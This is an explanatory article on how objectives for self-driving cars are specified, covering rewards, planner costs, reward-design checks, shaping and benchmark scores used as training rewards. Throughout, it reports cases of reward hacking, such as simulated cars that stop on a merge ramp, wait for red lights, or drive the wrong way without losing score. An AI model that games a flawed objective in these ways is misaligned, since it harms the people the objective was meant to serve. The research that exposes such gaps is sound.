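# Defining what a self-driving car should do: rewards, constraints, formal rules and safety envelopes

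## What a driving objective is, and how it can miss what people want

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. Some of these cars already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, an American company that runs such a service, reports a total of more than 200 million miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Many times a second, the software must choose among many possible movements, so it needs a standard for judging which is better. This standard is the driving objective. Engineers write it as a formula or a set of rules, or let a learning algorithm infer it from examples of driving. The car whose behaviour they are specifying is called the ego vehicle.

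People want many things from a car. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Those with a stake in the result include passengers, manufacturers, regulators and residents, and the weight of their interests varies by region. There is also no agreed definition of good driving to copy. In *Being good (at driving)*, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) found that more than a century of work on the question has produced no framing that aligns the many principles of good driving.

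### From sensors to steering

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a chain of sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data. Perception turns the data into a model of the surroundings that includes the positions of objects and the free space. Planning, where the objective is mainly used, predicts what other road users will do and picks a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Such a plan covers about ten seconds, according to *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022). Control works out the steering, throttle and brake commands needed to follow the trajectory, and the actuators carry them out.

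Some developers replace the whole chain with one "end-to-end" neural network that takes in sensor data and puts out driving commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports Waymo's complaint that its competitors increasingly rely on such systems. Waymo has a rival design to sell, but the choice does affect how easily people can inspect the objective. An engineer can look up the penalty for crossing a lane line in a separate planner, but not in a single network, where that preference exists only as an effect of training.

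A policy is the function that maps what the car observes to what it does, whether it fills one link of the chain or all of it. The two main ways to train a policy are imitation and reinforcement learning. In imitation, a form of supervised learning, the training data pair each situation with the action a human driver took, and the algorithm adjusts the policy until it reproduces those actions. The objective is then to drive as those drivers did, including their bad habits. In reinforcement learning, the policy has no example actions to copy. It acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a score for each step, and the algorithm changes the policy to increase the total score. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a past reliance on human driving data and a present training loop in which the software collects rewards and penalties in simulation.

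### Reward, return and cost

The formula that produces those numbers is the reward function, $R$. If the car is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and ends up in state $s_{t+1}$, the step earns $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The return of a whole drive $\tau$ is the sum of its rewards:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much future rewards count (Bista, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). With ten steps a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and a reward one minute away for about 0.25 per cent. Discounting makes learning easier, but it also makes the policy short-sighted. Knox and colleagues note that the undiscounted sum ($\gamma = 1$) is generally considered correct for drives with a definite end, although nearly all the driving papers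 they reviewed use discounting.

The same policy can lead to many different drives, depending on traffic and chance, so training aims at the average, the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[G(\tau)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. Suppose that a drive which arrives scores 10 and a drive which ends in a collision scores −500. A policy that crashes once in a hundred drives has an expected return of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9. A slower policy that never crashes, but loses points for time and scores 6 on every drive, comes out ahead. Now set the collision score at −200. The first policy rises to 7.9 and training will favour it. Nothing on the road has changed between the two cases, only a number in a file.

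Planners mostly minimise a cost. Multiplying a cost by −1 turns it into a reward, so any flaw in one as a statement of good driving is also a flaw in the other.

### Five places where an objective enters

The most obvious place to find a driving objective is the training reward. Another is the planner's cost, which need not match the reward. According to D'Amato and colleagues, modern planners search for the best trajectory that satisfies hard constraints, such as avoiding collisions or obeying traffic law, while keeping costs low, such as acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as roughness).

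A third set of requirements can go in a run-time check, which examines each plan before the car follows it. Waymo describes a separate onboard layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop when one fails.

Developers use evaluation scores to decide which version of the software to keep, so these scores matter even if the car never computes them. Waymo has an automated "Critic" that checks for undesirable driving, from legal violations to uncomfortable braking. A public example is *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark that turns 19 driving objectives into small programs, each of which scores the record of a simulated drive.

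There is also legal duty, which comes from outside the company and is written in words. The Uniform Vehicle Code, the model text behind American state traffic laws, requires a following distance that is "reasonable and prudent", which somebody has to turn into metres.

The five can conflict. Suppose the training reward gives only a small penalty for crossing a solid line, but the run-time check prohibits it. When an obstacle blocks the lane, the policy will keep proposing to cross the line to get round it, and the check will keep rejecting the proposal. The car then stays stopped, which neither team of engineers intended.

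### The specification gap

A specification gap is a difference between the written objective and what people want, such that a policy can score better on the objective while giving people less of what they want. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which cars on a ramp had to merge onto a highway. The aim was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Policies with larger networks earned more reward by stopping on the ramp and never merging. The cars on the highway far outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. The average commute also got longer, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

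Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour that raises the written reward while making the intended outcome worse. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the software is often optimising the objective exactly as specified. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies the software is at fault when it has correctly optimised a flawed formula.

A reward can differ from what people want without causing harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a general analysis of AI failures, offers a good test, which is whether optimising the written criterion can select behaviour that violates the intended requirements. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Pan and colleagues also tried four deliberately faulty traffic rewards. Three made the true outcome worse, but the fourth, which penalised acceleration too lightly, did not.

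Gaps take three main forms.

If the formula has no term for an outcome, that outcome does not affect the policy's score. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that counts progress but not the passengers' experience, which would likely lead to harsh acceleration and jerk. A reward can also leave out parts of the road. One of the faulty rewards in the merging study measured speed only near the merge, so delays elsewhere did not lower the reward.

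**A wrong trade-off between outcomes.** The formula can include every outcome but weigh them wrongly against each other, as with the collision score of −200 above. It can also put too much weight on avoiding risk. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 experts on automated driving, one of whom remarked that prioritizing zero risk could mean no movement at all.

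**A rule can fit ordinary situations and fail in unusual ones.** "Drive at up to the speed limit when the lane is free" works on most streets. Ullrich and colleagues describe a street where school has just let out, a school bus is waiting on one side, and children may step out between parked cars on the other. The lane is free, so the rule allows the car to drive at the limit, but that may be too fast. Rules can also fail by being too strict. *CARE Drive* (2026) draws on a real drive in which a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a cyclist for an extended period on a narrow road where double solid yellow lines prohibited crossing.

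These forms overlap, and the school street could also be described as a missing term for the risk to hidden children. The distinction is still useful because each form needs a different repair: adding a term, changing a number, or rewriting the conditions of a rule. Some gaps probably can't be fixed in any of these ways. *Safe AI* (2022) calls a discrepancy between intended and specified functionality a "semantic gap", and traces part of it to decisions that used to rest on human intuition or ethical judgement, which nobody knows how to specify.

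### Faults that are not in the objective

A car can also drive badly with a perfectly good objective. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) separates the behaviour people require, the behaviour engineers specify and the behaviour the system implements. The specification gap lies between required and specified behaviour. Three common faults lie between specified and implemented behaviour:

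- Perception error: at dusk the software takes a cyclist for a roadside sign and passes too close, although the objective penalises close passes heavily.
- Incomplete training: the engineers stop training early, and the policy still brakes late for red lights. More training on the same reward would cure it.
- Unfamiliar input: the policy learned to brake on dry simulated roads and meets ice. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) treats this kind of mismatch between training model and real environment as a separate reason why an agent misses its goal.

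If bad behaviour would persist or get worse even with flawless perception, unlimited training and a simulator that matches the world exactly, there is a specification gap. If it would disappear under those conditions, the objective was probably not to blame. The merging cars are an example of a specification gap, since the more capable networks did more harm.

Real cases often mix failures of comprehension and specification. If the software on the school street never inferred that school had ended, the failure is one of comprehension. If it did, but the objective still favoured the full legal speed, the specification is at fault. An outsider who sees only the car's movements cannot tell which it was, so incidents on public roads are hard to interpret. The safety standard ISO 21448 allows for both causes. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the standard covers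 insufficient specification as well as insufficient performance.

### A double-parked van

The following sections use one scene to compare methods. A two-way street has one lane in each direction and a solid centre line. A delivery van is double-parked in the self-driving car's lane, and the car cannot pass without crossing the line. An oncoming car is 60 metres away, travelling at 50 km/h. The van hides the road just beyond it, where a pedestrian may be about to step out.

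Ordinary street scenes can hide pedestrians from a car. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) mentions double-parked delivery trucks as a feature of San Francisco and Phoenix, and describes an added test in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of one. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) notes that even a fairly small hidden area can conceal a child, and that young children may walk into the road regardless of who has right of way.

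The instruction "be safe" does not settle how fast the car should pass, because driving slowly makes it easier to stop for someone who steps out but leaves the car in the opposing lane for longer. Suppose passing takes 15 metres of driving in that lane, the car needs half a second to react, and it brakes at 6 m/s². At 10 km/h it can stop within about 2 metres if someone steps out, but it spends 5.4 seconds on the wrong side, and the oncoming car would have to start at least 90 metres away. At 30 km/h it is back in its lane after 1.8 seconds with some 20 metres to spare, but it needs about 10 metres to stop and could not do so in time for a child who appears 5 metres ahead.

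Most drivers would let the oncoming car go by, edge out until they can see, and pass slowly. But more cars may follow. If only avoiding risk counts, the ego vehicle should stay where it is for as long as any doubt remains, and behind a van some doubt always remains. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues more generally that driving becomes impossible for anyone who must allow for the worst that others might do. Experts interviewed by Suryana and colleagues noted that prolonged hesitation can also raise the risk as the traffic around the car changes. So the objective has to state how much risk is acceptable for how much progress.

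Even an objective of obeying the law can depend on a judgment about what is safe. Whether a car may cross a solid line varies with the country and the circumstances. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) paraphrases Britain's Highway Code as allowing a driver to cross double white lines to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe to do so. Some American codes allow crossing to avoid an obstruction, and D'Amato and colleagues think a developer may count a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and let the car cross "when reasonably safe".

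The law's emergency exception does not apply here. According to an interview in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, crossing a double yellow line to avoid hitting a cyclist may violate the traffic code without breaking the law, because it was necessary to prevent a collision. The van causes only delay, not imminent harm. D'Amato and colleagues also warn that a court may find it negligent to move into an area the car cannot see.

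Suryana and colleagues asked experts about a similar case, a slow cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines. The experts put safety first and were flexible about the rule. An engineer has to be more precise. If the software treats the solid line as absolute, the car waits until the van's driver comes back. If it allows an exception, someone has to define an obstruction so that it excludes a van queuing at a red light, and specify how long the car should wait before passing and how slowly it should pass.

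## Weighted-sum rewards and the tests that expose their errors

In reinforcement learning, engineers usually settle such trade-offs by giving each consideration a number and adding the numbers up. A step of driving earns a little for distance covered, loses a lot for a collision, and gains or loses small amounts for comfort and for keeping to traffic rules:

$$R = w_{\text{progress}}\, r_{\text{progress}} + w_{\text{safety}}\, r_{\text{safety}} + w_{\text{comfort}}\, r_{\text{comfort}} + w_{\text{rules}}\, r_{\text{rules}}$$

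Each $r$ measures one aspect of the step, and its weight $w$ sets how much that aspect counts. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) found that driving research commonly used linear sums of this kind and that the terms were hard to balance. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorted the terms into the four groups above. It lists 13 works that add the terms without weights and nine that set the weights by hand. A sum without weights still trades one term against another, because the choice of units determines how much each term counts. If a collision subtracts 10 points and each metre per second of speed adds one point per step, a single step at 10 metres per second offsets a collision.

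A typical example comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Knox and colleagues reproduce its reward, which amounts to:

$$r = \Delta d + \frac{\Delta v}{20} - \frac{\Delta c}{50\,000} - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o)$$

Here $d$ is progress along the route in metres, $v$ is speed in km/h, $c$ is collision damage, and $s$ and $o$ are the shares of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the opposite lane. $\Delta$ is the change since the previous step. Knox and colleagues give the damage scale as 0 to 1. On that scale, the penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. If the scale ran from 0 to 1,000,000 instead, the penalty would still only equal the reward for driving 20 metres.

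Some problems remain whatever the weights. For example, a sum treats every kilometre as equally valuable. Knox and colleagues compare a ride service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. A progress term proportional to distance scores the two services equally, but the researchers would much rather use the one that cancels. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a fixed collision penalty also treats a low-speed scrape like hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

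### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for examining a reward function that don't depend on any particular learning algorithm. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began. They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the authors for information the papers lacked.

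| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward contains hints about how to drive, with no good argument that they are harmless |
| Preference order | People agree that one drive is better, but the other has the higher return |
| Risk tolerance | The reward makes driving worthwhile at a crash rate people would not accept |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained cars show a pattern of bad behaviour that raises their return |
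| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no term |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | Engineers adjusted the reward until the trained car drove well |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the conditions that end a drive |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward has a fault. The other four only give warnings.

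### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The preference check needs two drives that anyone can easily rank. Knox and colleagues chose a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that never leaves its parking space. Staying parked is useless, but it is clearly better than a drive that is certain to end in a crash.

The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crashing car a higher return than the parked car. Under the CARLA reward, with a 1 km route and a speed of 60 km/h, the crashing car earns 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, then loses about 2 for leaving its lane. It ends with 501 points, and the parked car ends with 0. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.

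These returns depend on assumptions about route length and speed, though small changes would hardly close a 500-point gap. They are also undiscounted. Discounting usually makes the problem worse for rewards based on progress or speed, because at the start of the drive a crash thirty seconds away then counts for little, while the first metres of progress count almost in full.

Penalties for waiting can produce the same error. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that drives into a stationary obstacle because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision. One 2019 reward in the Knox survey subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so a car that waits ten seconds behind the double-parked van loses as many points as it would by ramming it. If the van stays until the 50-second time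 limit, the waiting car loses 50 points. Leaving the lane would subtract only one point and end the drive.

### How much driving is worth one crash

A reward can rank the parked car above the crash and still tolerate far too much risk. To measure the tolerance, Knox and colleagues look for an indifference point. This is the probability of success $p$ at which setting out has the same expected return as staying parked:

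$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose the reward is +1 per kilometre, the trip is 10 km long and a collision costs 20 points. A parked car scores 0, a successful trip scores 10, and a crash halfway scores 5 − 20 = −15. Setting $0 = 10p - 15(1-p)$ gives $p = 0.6$, so there are 1.5 successful trips for every crash. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash gives the distance:

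$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times 10 = (1.5 + 0.5) \times 10 = 20$$

Under this reward, a car that crashes once every 21 km is worth sending out.

The result equals the penalty for a trip of any length. If a trip is $L$ kilometres long and the penalty is $C$, a halfway crash scores $L/2 - C$. At the indifference point, the number of completed trips per crash is $p/(1-p) = C/L - 1/2$. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash and multiplying by $L$ gives $C$ kilometres per crash. An engineer who wants a million kilometres per crash therefore needs a penalty of a million points. Most penalties in the survey were between 1 and 100 points, often alongside progress rewards much larger than one point per kilometre.

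Only two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. One, for crossing intersections, subtracts 10 points for a collision, adds 1 for getting across and subtracts a little for time. Its indifference point is 0.11 km per crash. The other, for driving through crowds, has a collision penalty that starts at 500 points and grows with the square of the speed. Its indifference point is 1.02 km per crash.

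For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would be acceptable. The comparison is rough because the human figures cover police-reported crashes in all kinds of driving, while the two strictest rewards came from simulated trips of about 20 and 40 metres through places with many traffic conflicts. Crashes per kilometre should be more frequent there, but probably not 2,000 times more frequent.

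The calculation does not determine the right penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms need no separate weights. Governments already put prices on some of the outcomes. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure it uses to value small reductions in the risk of death. If a kilometre of travel were worth one dollar, a car would have to drive 11.6 million kilometres per death to offset a penalty of that size. Comfort and obedience to the law are harder to price. Breaking a traffic law, for example, can lead to a fine, time in court and trouble for other people.

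### The car that learns not to move

Researchers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties small. An untrained policy crashes almost at once, so if each crash loses a million points and parking loses none, the algorithm soon learns to stay parked. Parking does score higher than driving under the current policy, but a parked car gathers no experience, so the policy never becomes good enough to make driving worthwhile.

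Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they reject lenient penalties as the answer. How large a penalty the learner can learn under depends on how well it already drives, whereas the reward should describe the task, which stays the same. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Alternatively, engineers could start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, which leaves the final objective unchanged.

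They tested neither idea and left it to future work to show that training can succeed without low penalties. There is some evidence that a good start helps. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) discuss an earlier system whose reward contained only penalties for collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, standing still would be the best policy under that reward. The system learned to drive because it was also trained to imitate human drivers, and because the simulator replayed recorded traffic, which ran into any car that stood still. Another option is to replace the penalty with a limit on collisions, as in constrained reinforcement learning.

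### Reward shaping

A car that is rewarded only on arrival gets almost no guidance at first, because it almost never arrives. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards during the trip for driving behavior, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, rather than for outcomes people want for their own sake.

Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers. The rewards encouraged cars to stay centred, steer straight, overtake, or keep away from other vehicles. These habits usually go with good driving, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. In the racing game, the researchers noticed that their cars missed the fastest line because the reward encouraged them to stay in the centre of the track.

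CIRL, a driving system from 2018, earns points equal to its speed in km/h at each step of a tenth of a second, and loses 100 points at each step in which it overlaps the opposite lane. Passing the van at 30 km/h takes 1.8 seconds in that lane, or 18 steps, for a net loss of 1,260 points. If the car then drives on at 60 km/h, it recovers the loss in about two seconds. But CIRL's discount factor is 0.9 per step, so rewards more than a second or two away count for little. The discounted return is about −500 for passing and 0 for waiting, so under this reward the car should wait behind the van for ever.

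Knox and colleagues count the lane penalty as shaping, but an engineer could reasonably call it a traffic rule. They admit that the classification is partly subjective when a paper does not separate its true reward from its training aids. None of the eight shaped rewards they studied in detail came with that separation.

Shaping can be made safe. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

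$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, is a number that depends only on the state. Over a drive of $T$ steps the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever a drive can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That term depends only on where the drive started, so it shifts the return of every policy equally and cannot change their ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in some tasks.

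Suppose an engineer encourages lane-keeping by setting the potential to minus the distance from the lane's centre. A car that pulls out to pass the van then loses points on the way out and regains them when it returns. Unlike CIRL's penalty, this loss does not grow with the time spent outside the lane.

The condition about endings is easy to overlook. Suppose the potential on a 10 km trip is minus the remaining distance in kilometres, with no discounting. The car then gains one point per kilometre, as with an ordinary progress reward. If it crashes halfway, the potential must jump from −5 to 0, which gives the car another 5 points. A parked car gains all 10 when its time runs out. Awarding these final points, even after a crash, keeps the total bonus the same for every outcome. Without them, crashing halfway earns 5 points more than staying parked, and a bonus meant only to aid training changes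 the objective.

### Loopholes and trial and error

Some faults appear only after training. In the classic example, a car drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. Jaeger and colleagues found a less obvious fault in Roach, a popular driving system trained in CARLA. Its reward is highest when the car matches a target speed set by a hand-written planner, and the target at a red light is zero. A car waiting at a red light therefore receives the full speed reward without any risk of a collision. CARLA's lights stay red for long periods and turn green only briefly, and some of the cars learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. Many stopped doing this with further training but still slowed down as they approached a green light, presumably to increase their chance of reaching it on red.

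To confirm a suspected loophole, Knox and colleagues recommend calculating the return of the observed drive and of a nearly identical one without the bad behaviour. If the worse drive scores higher, the flaw is probably in the reward. They saw no blatant loopholes in the papers they reviewed, but they think researchers may have already removed them by tuning the rewards.

All eight author teams that explained how they had designed their rewards had tuned them by trial and error. They wrote down a linear sum, trained a car, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. But the final weights may suit only one algorithm, one length of training and one set of roads. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward favours whichever one the researchers used while tuning it. Knox and colleagues do not object to tuning a separate shaping reward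 this way, and they think it reasonable to change the main reward if watching the car has changed the designers' minds about what good driving is.

Redundant terms make tuning harder. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, damage to the ego vehicle counts twice, and raising either weight has side effects that are hard to follow.

Only one of the ten papers studied in detail fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions, so outsiders often could not have checked the results. These details can change which behaviour the reward favours. For example, if every step carries a small penalty, the time limit determines the total penalty for standing still.

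### Practice since the survey

Abouelazm and colleagues found similar problems in their 2024 review. Nine of the works they covered had no comfort term, and none adjusted its reward to the driving context. They found no framework for validating a reward apart from the checks of Knox and colleagues, which they considered hard to carry out by hand in complicated traffic. The similarity is weaker evidence of stagnation than it seems, because at least five of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail also appear in the review.

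In *LA-RL*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a highway car on a sum of terms for speed, lane changes, overtaking, collisions and closeness to other vehicles, with a separate planner to keep its actions safe. Their reward adds a bonus for changing lanes, unless the car does it so often that it weaves, whereas two of the rewards in the Knox survey subtracted points for lane changes. Drivers presumably want the car to change lanes only when it is useful. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) still describe the weighted sum as common practice, though they prefer to rank the objectives.

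Other researchers have kept the weighted sum and tried to make it more systematic. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm and colleagues put every term on a scale from 0 to 1 and derive most of the weights from a priority order. They add a penalty for risky closeness to other vehicles and remove the penalty for running out of time, so that a car can wait without losing points. At simulated intersections without traffic lights, collisions fell by an average of 21 per cent compared with older rewards. They still tuned the weight of collisions and arrivals by experiment, and they avoided giving progress the lowest priority because they feared the car would never move.

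CaRL goes furthest in removing the hints. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor $p_t$ is 1 in normal driving and lower during an offence such as speeding. A collision ends the drive and brings a final penalty $T$ of 1 point. The whole route is worth 100 points, so no loophole can produce endless reward.

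Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with Roach's in CARLA, using a driving score that multiplies route completion by a factor that falls with every infraction. Their algorithm learns from batches of recorded steps. With batches of 256, the hints helped, and Roach's reward reached a score of 34 compared with 21 for the simple one. With batches of 1,024, the simple reward rose to 38, while Roach's fell to 2 because its cars got stuck standing still on many routes, where they were still rewarded for their position and direction. Larger batches make it practical to train on much more data, and with 300 million steps CaRL reached 64. All of these tests were in simulation, with perfect information about the surroundings.

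A car can learn to drive in traffic without being told how at every step, at least in simulation, which is one part of what Knox and colleagues hoped for. But Jaeger and colleagues kept the collision penalty at 1 point so that a car that had just begun learning would not lose by setting off. As a result, the reward fails the simplest check, because a crash halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car scores 0.

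They designed the reward so that completing the whole route without an infraction earns both the highest reward and the highest driving score. This doesn't guarantee that the two measures rank imperfect policies in the same order. Leaving discounting aside, a car that completes 95 trips in 100 and crashes halfway on the other five averages a reward of 97.45 points, more than the 97 points for a car that never crashes but always stops safely after 97 per cent of the route.

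## What happens when a benchmark score is used as the reward

One way to keep a reward consistent with a test score is to use the score as the reward. Since 2025, several research groups have done this with the score from NAVSIM, a benchmark for planners that turn sensor data directly into a trajectory. Older benchmarks often measured how far a planned trajectory was from the human driver's. *NAVSIM* (2024) points out that this measure penalizes a safe route if the human chose a different one, and that on one popular dataset a planner matched the best results by extrapolating the car's past motion, without using camera data.

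### How the PDM score works

Each NAVSIM scene is a moment from a real recorded drive. The planner receives sensor data, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, straight or right. It then outputs a trajectory for the next four seconds, which it cannot revise. A simulated controller steers a simple model of the car along that trajectory, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements without reacting to the car.

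The simulator grades the resulting motion with the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDM score (PDMS):

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

The first two factors, NC and DAC, multiply the rest of the score, so a 0 in either makes the whole score 0. NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 if it does not. EP is the car's progress as a share of what a rule-based planner with perfect information could safely achieve. TTC (time-to-collision) is 0 if the car would soon hit another road user at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise. C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits.

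Suppose the rule-based planner would get past the double-parked van and cover 20 metres in four seconds. A car that pulls out smoothly and covers 16 metres has an EP of 0.8 and full marks on everything else, so it scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.917. If it comes too close to the oncoming car, it loses the TTC points and scores 0.5. Waiting behind the van scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.583, and hitting the oncoming car scores 0.

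A crash therefore scores lower than standing still, which was not true of most rewards that Knox and colleagues examined. But a planner that often crashes can still outscore one that always waits safely. NAVSIM averages the scores of all scenes, so a planner that drives perfectly in 60 scenes out of 100 and crashes in the other 40 averages 0.60. A planner that always waits safely averages 0.583 if every scene is like the one with the van. The formula has to be applied to each scene before averaging, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying it to averaged subscores.

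### From test to training target

Planners began to use the score almost immediately. The winner of the first NAVSIM competition, in 2024, trained a network to predict the subscores of many candidate trajectories and used the predictions to help choose one. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ReCogDrive*, went further and made the score the reward. Their planner first learns to imitate human drivers. It then generates a group of trajectories for each scene, and the simulator gives each one a PDM score $r_i$. The algorithm converts these scores into advantages:

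$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes trajectories with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A second term in the training formula keeps the planner close to the behaviour it first learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.868 to 0.896.

The score has other uses in newer systems. *DriveVLA-M0* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find scenes in which its planner did badly, and uses a similar score to choose the final trajectory. Its planner scores 0.941, compared with 0.946 for the best version of DrivoR, the planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026), and 0.948 for the recorded human drivers.

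This near-tie is weak evidence that the planners drive as well as people. The humans lose points almost entirely on progress, where they average 0.875, because the rule-based planner advances further than they do. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowR2A*, report a higher progress score of 0.901 for their planner. They also found that high-scoring trajectories often lie close to the limits set by the gates. When they asked an early version of their planner for trajectories with higher scores, its overall results got worse.

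### Where the score loses information

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined whether a higher score still indicates better driving once planners have optimised it. They divide scoring into four stages:

1. Execution: the controller turns the requested trajectory into motion.
2. Measurement: the software measures quantities such as acceleration and position from that motion.
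3. Subscore mapping: each quantity becomes a number between 0 and 1, often by a pass-or-fail test.
4. Aggregation: the formula combines the subscores.

If a difference between two plans disappears at one stage, no later stage can recover it. The researchers looked for this by making controlled changes to trajectories, then compared released planners before and after optimisation on 12,146 test scenes.

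| Planner | PDMS | Direction compliance | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| DiffusionDrive v1 → v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
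| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.849 → 0.840 | 0.39 → 0.25 |

Heading jitter measures, in radians, how unsteadily a planned path turns, and lower is better. For the first five planners, the table compares a version trained by imitation with one trained by reinforcement learning. TOAD instead leaves the DrivoR network unchanged and searches for trajectories with a higher predicted score while the car is driving. The changes in TOAD's PDMS and Qwen-Drive's direction compliance are too small to distinguish from zero.

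NAVSIM's software checks whether the car drives against traffic but gives the result a weight of zero in the overall score, PDMS. Zhu and colleagues took trajectories that followed the route and shifted them sideways by up to 3.5 metres, keeping the speed the same. They kept 42 pairs in which the original and shifted trajectories both passed the gates, made almost equal progress and had identical time-to-collision and comfort scores. The shifted trajectories went the wrong way for 8.80 metres on average, yet the mean difference in PDMS was 0.000019. Giving direction a weight of 5 would have lowered the shifted trajectories' scores by 0.278, and making it a gate would have lowered them by 0.797.

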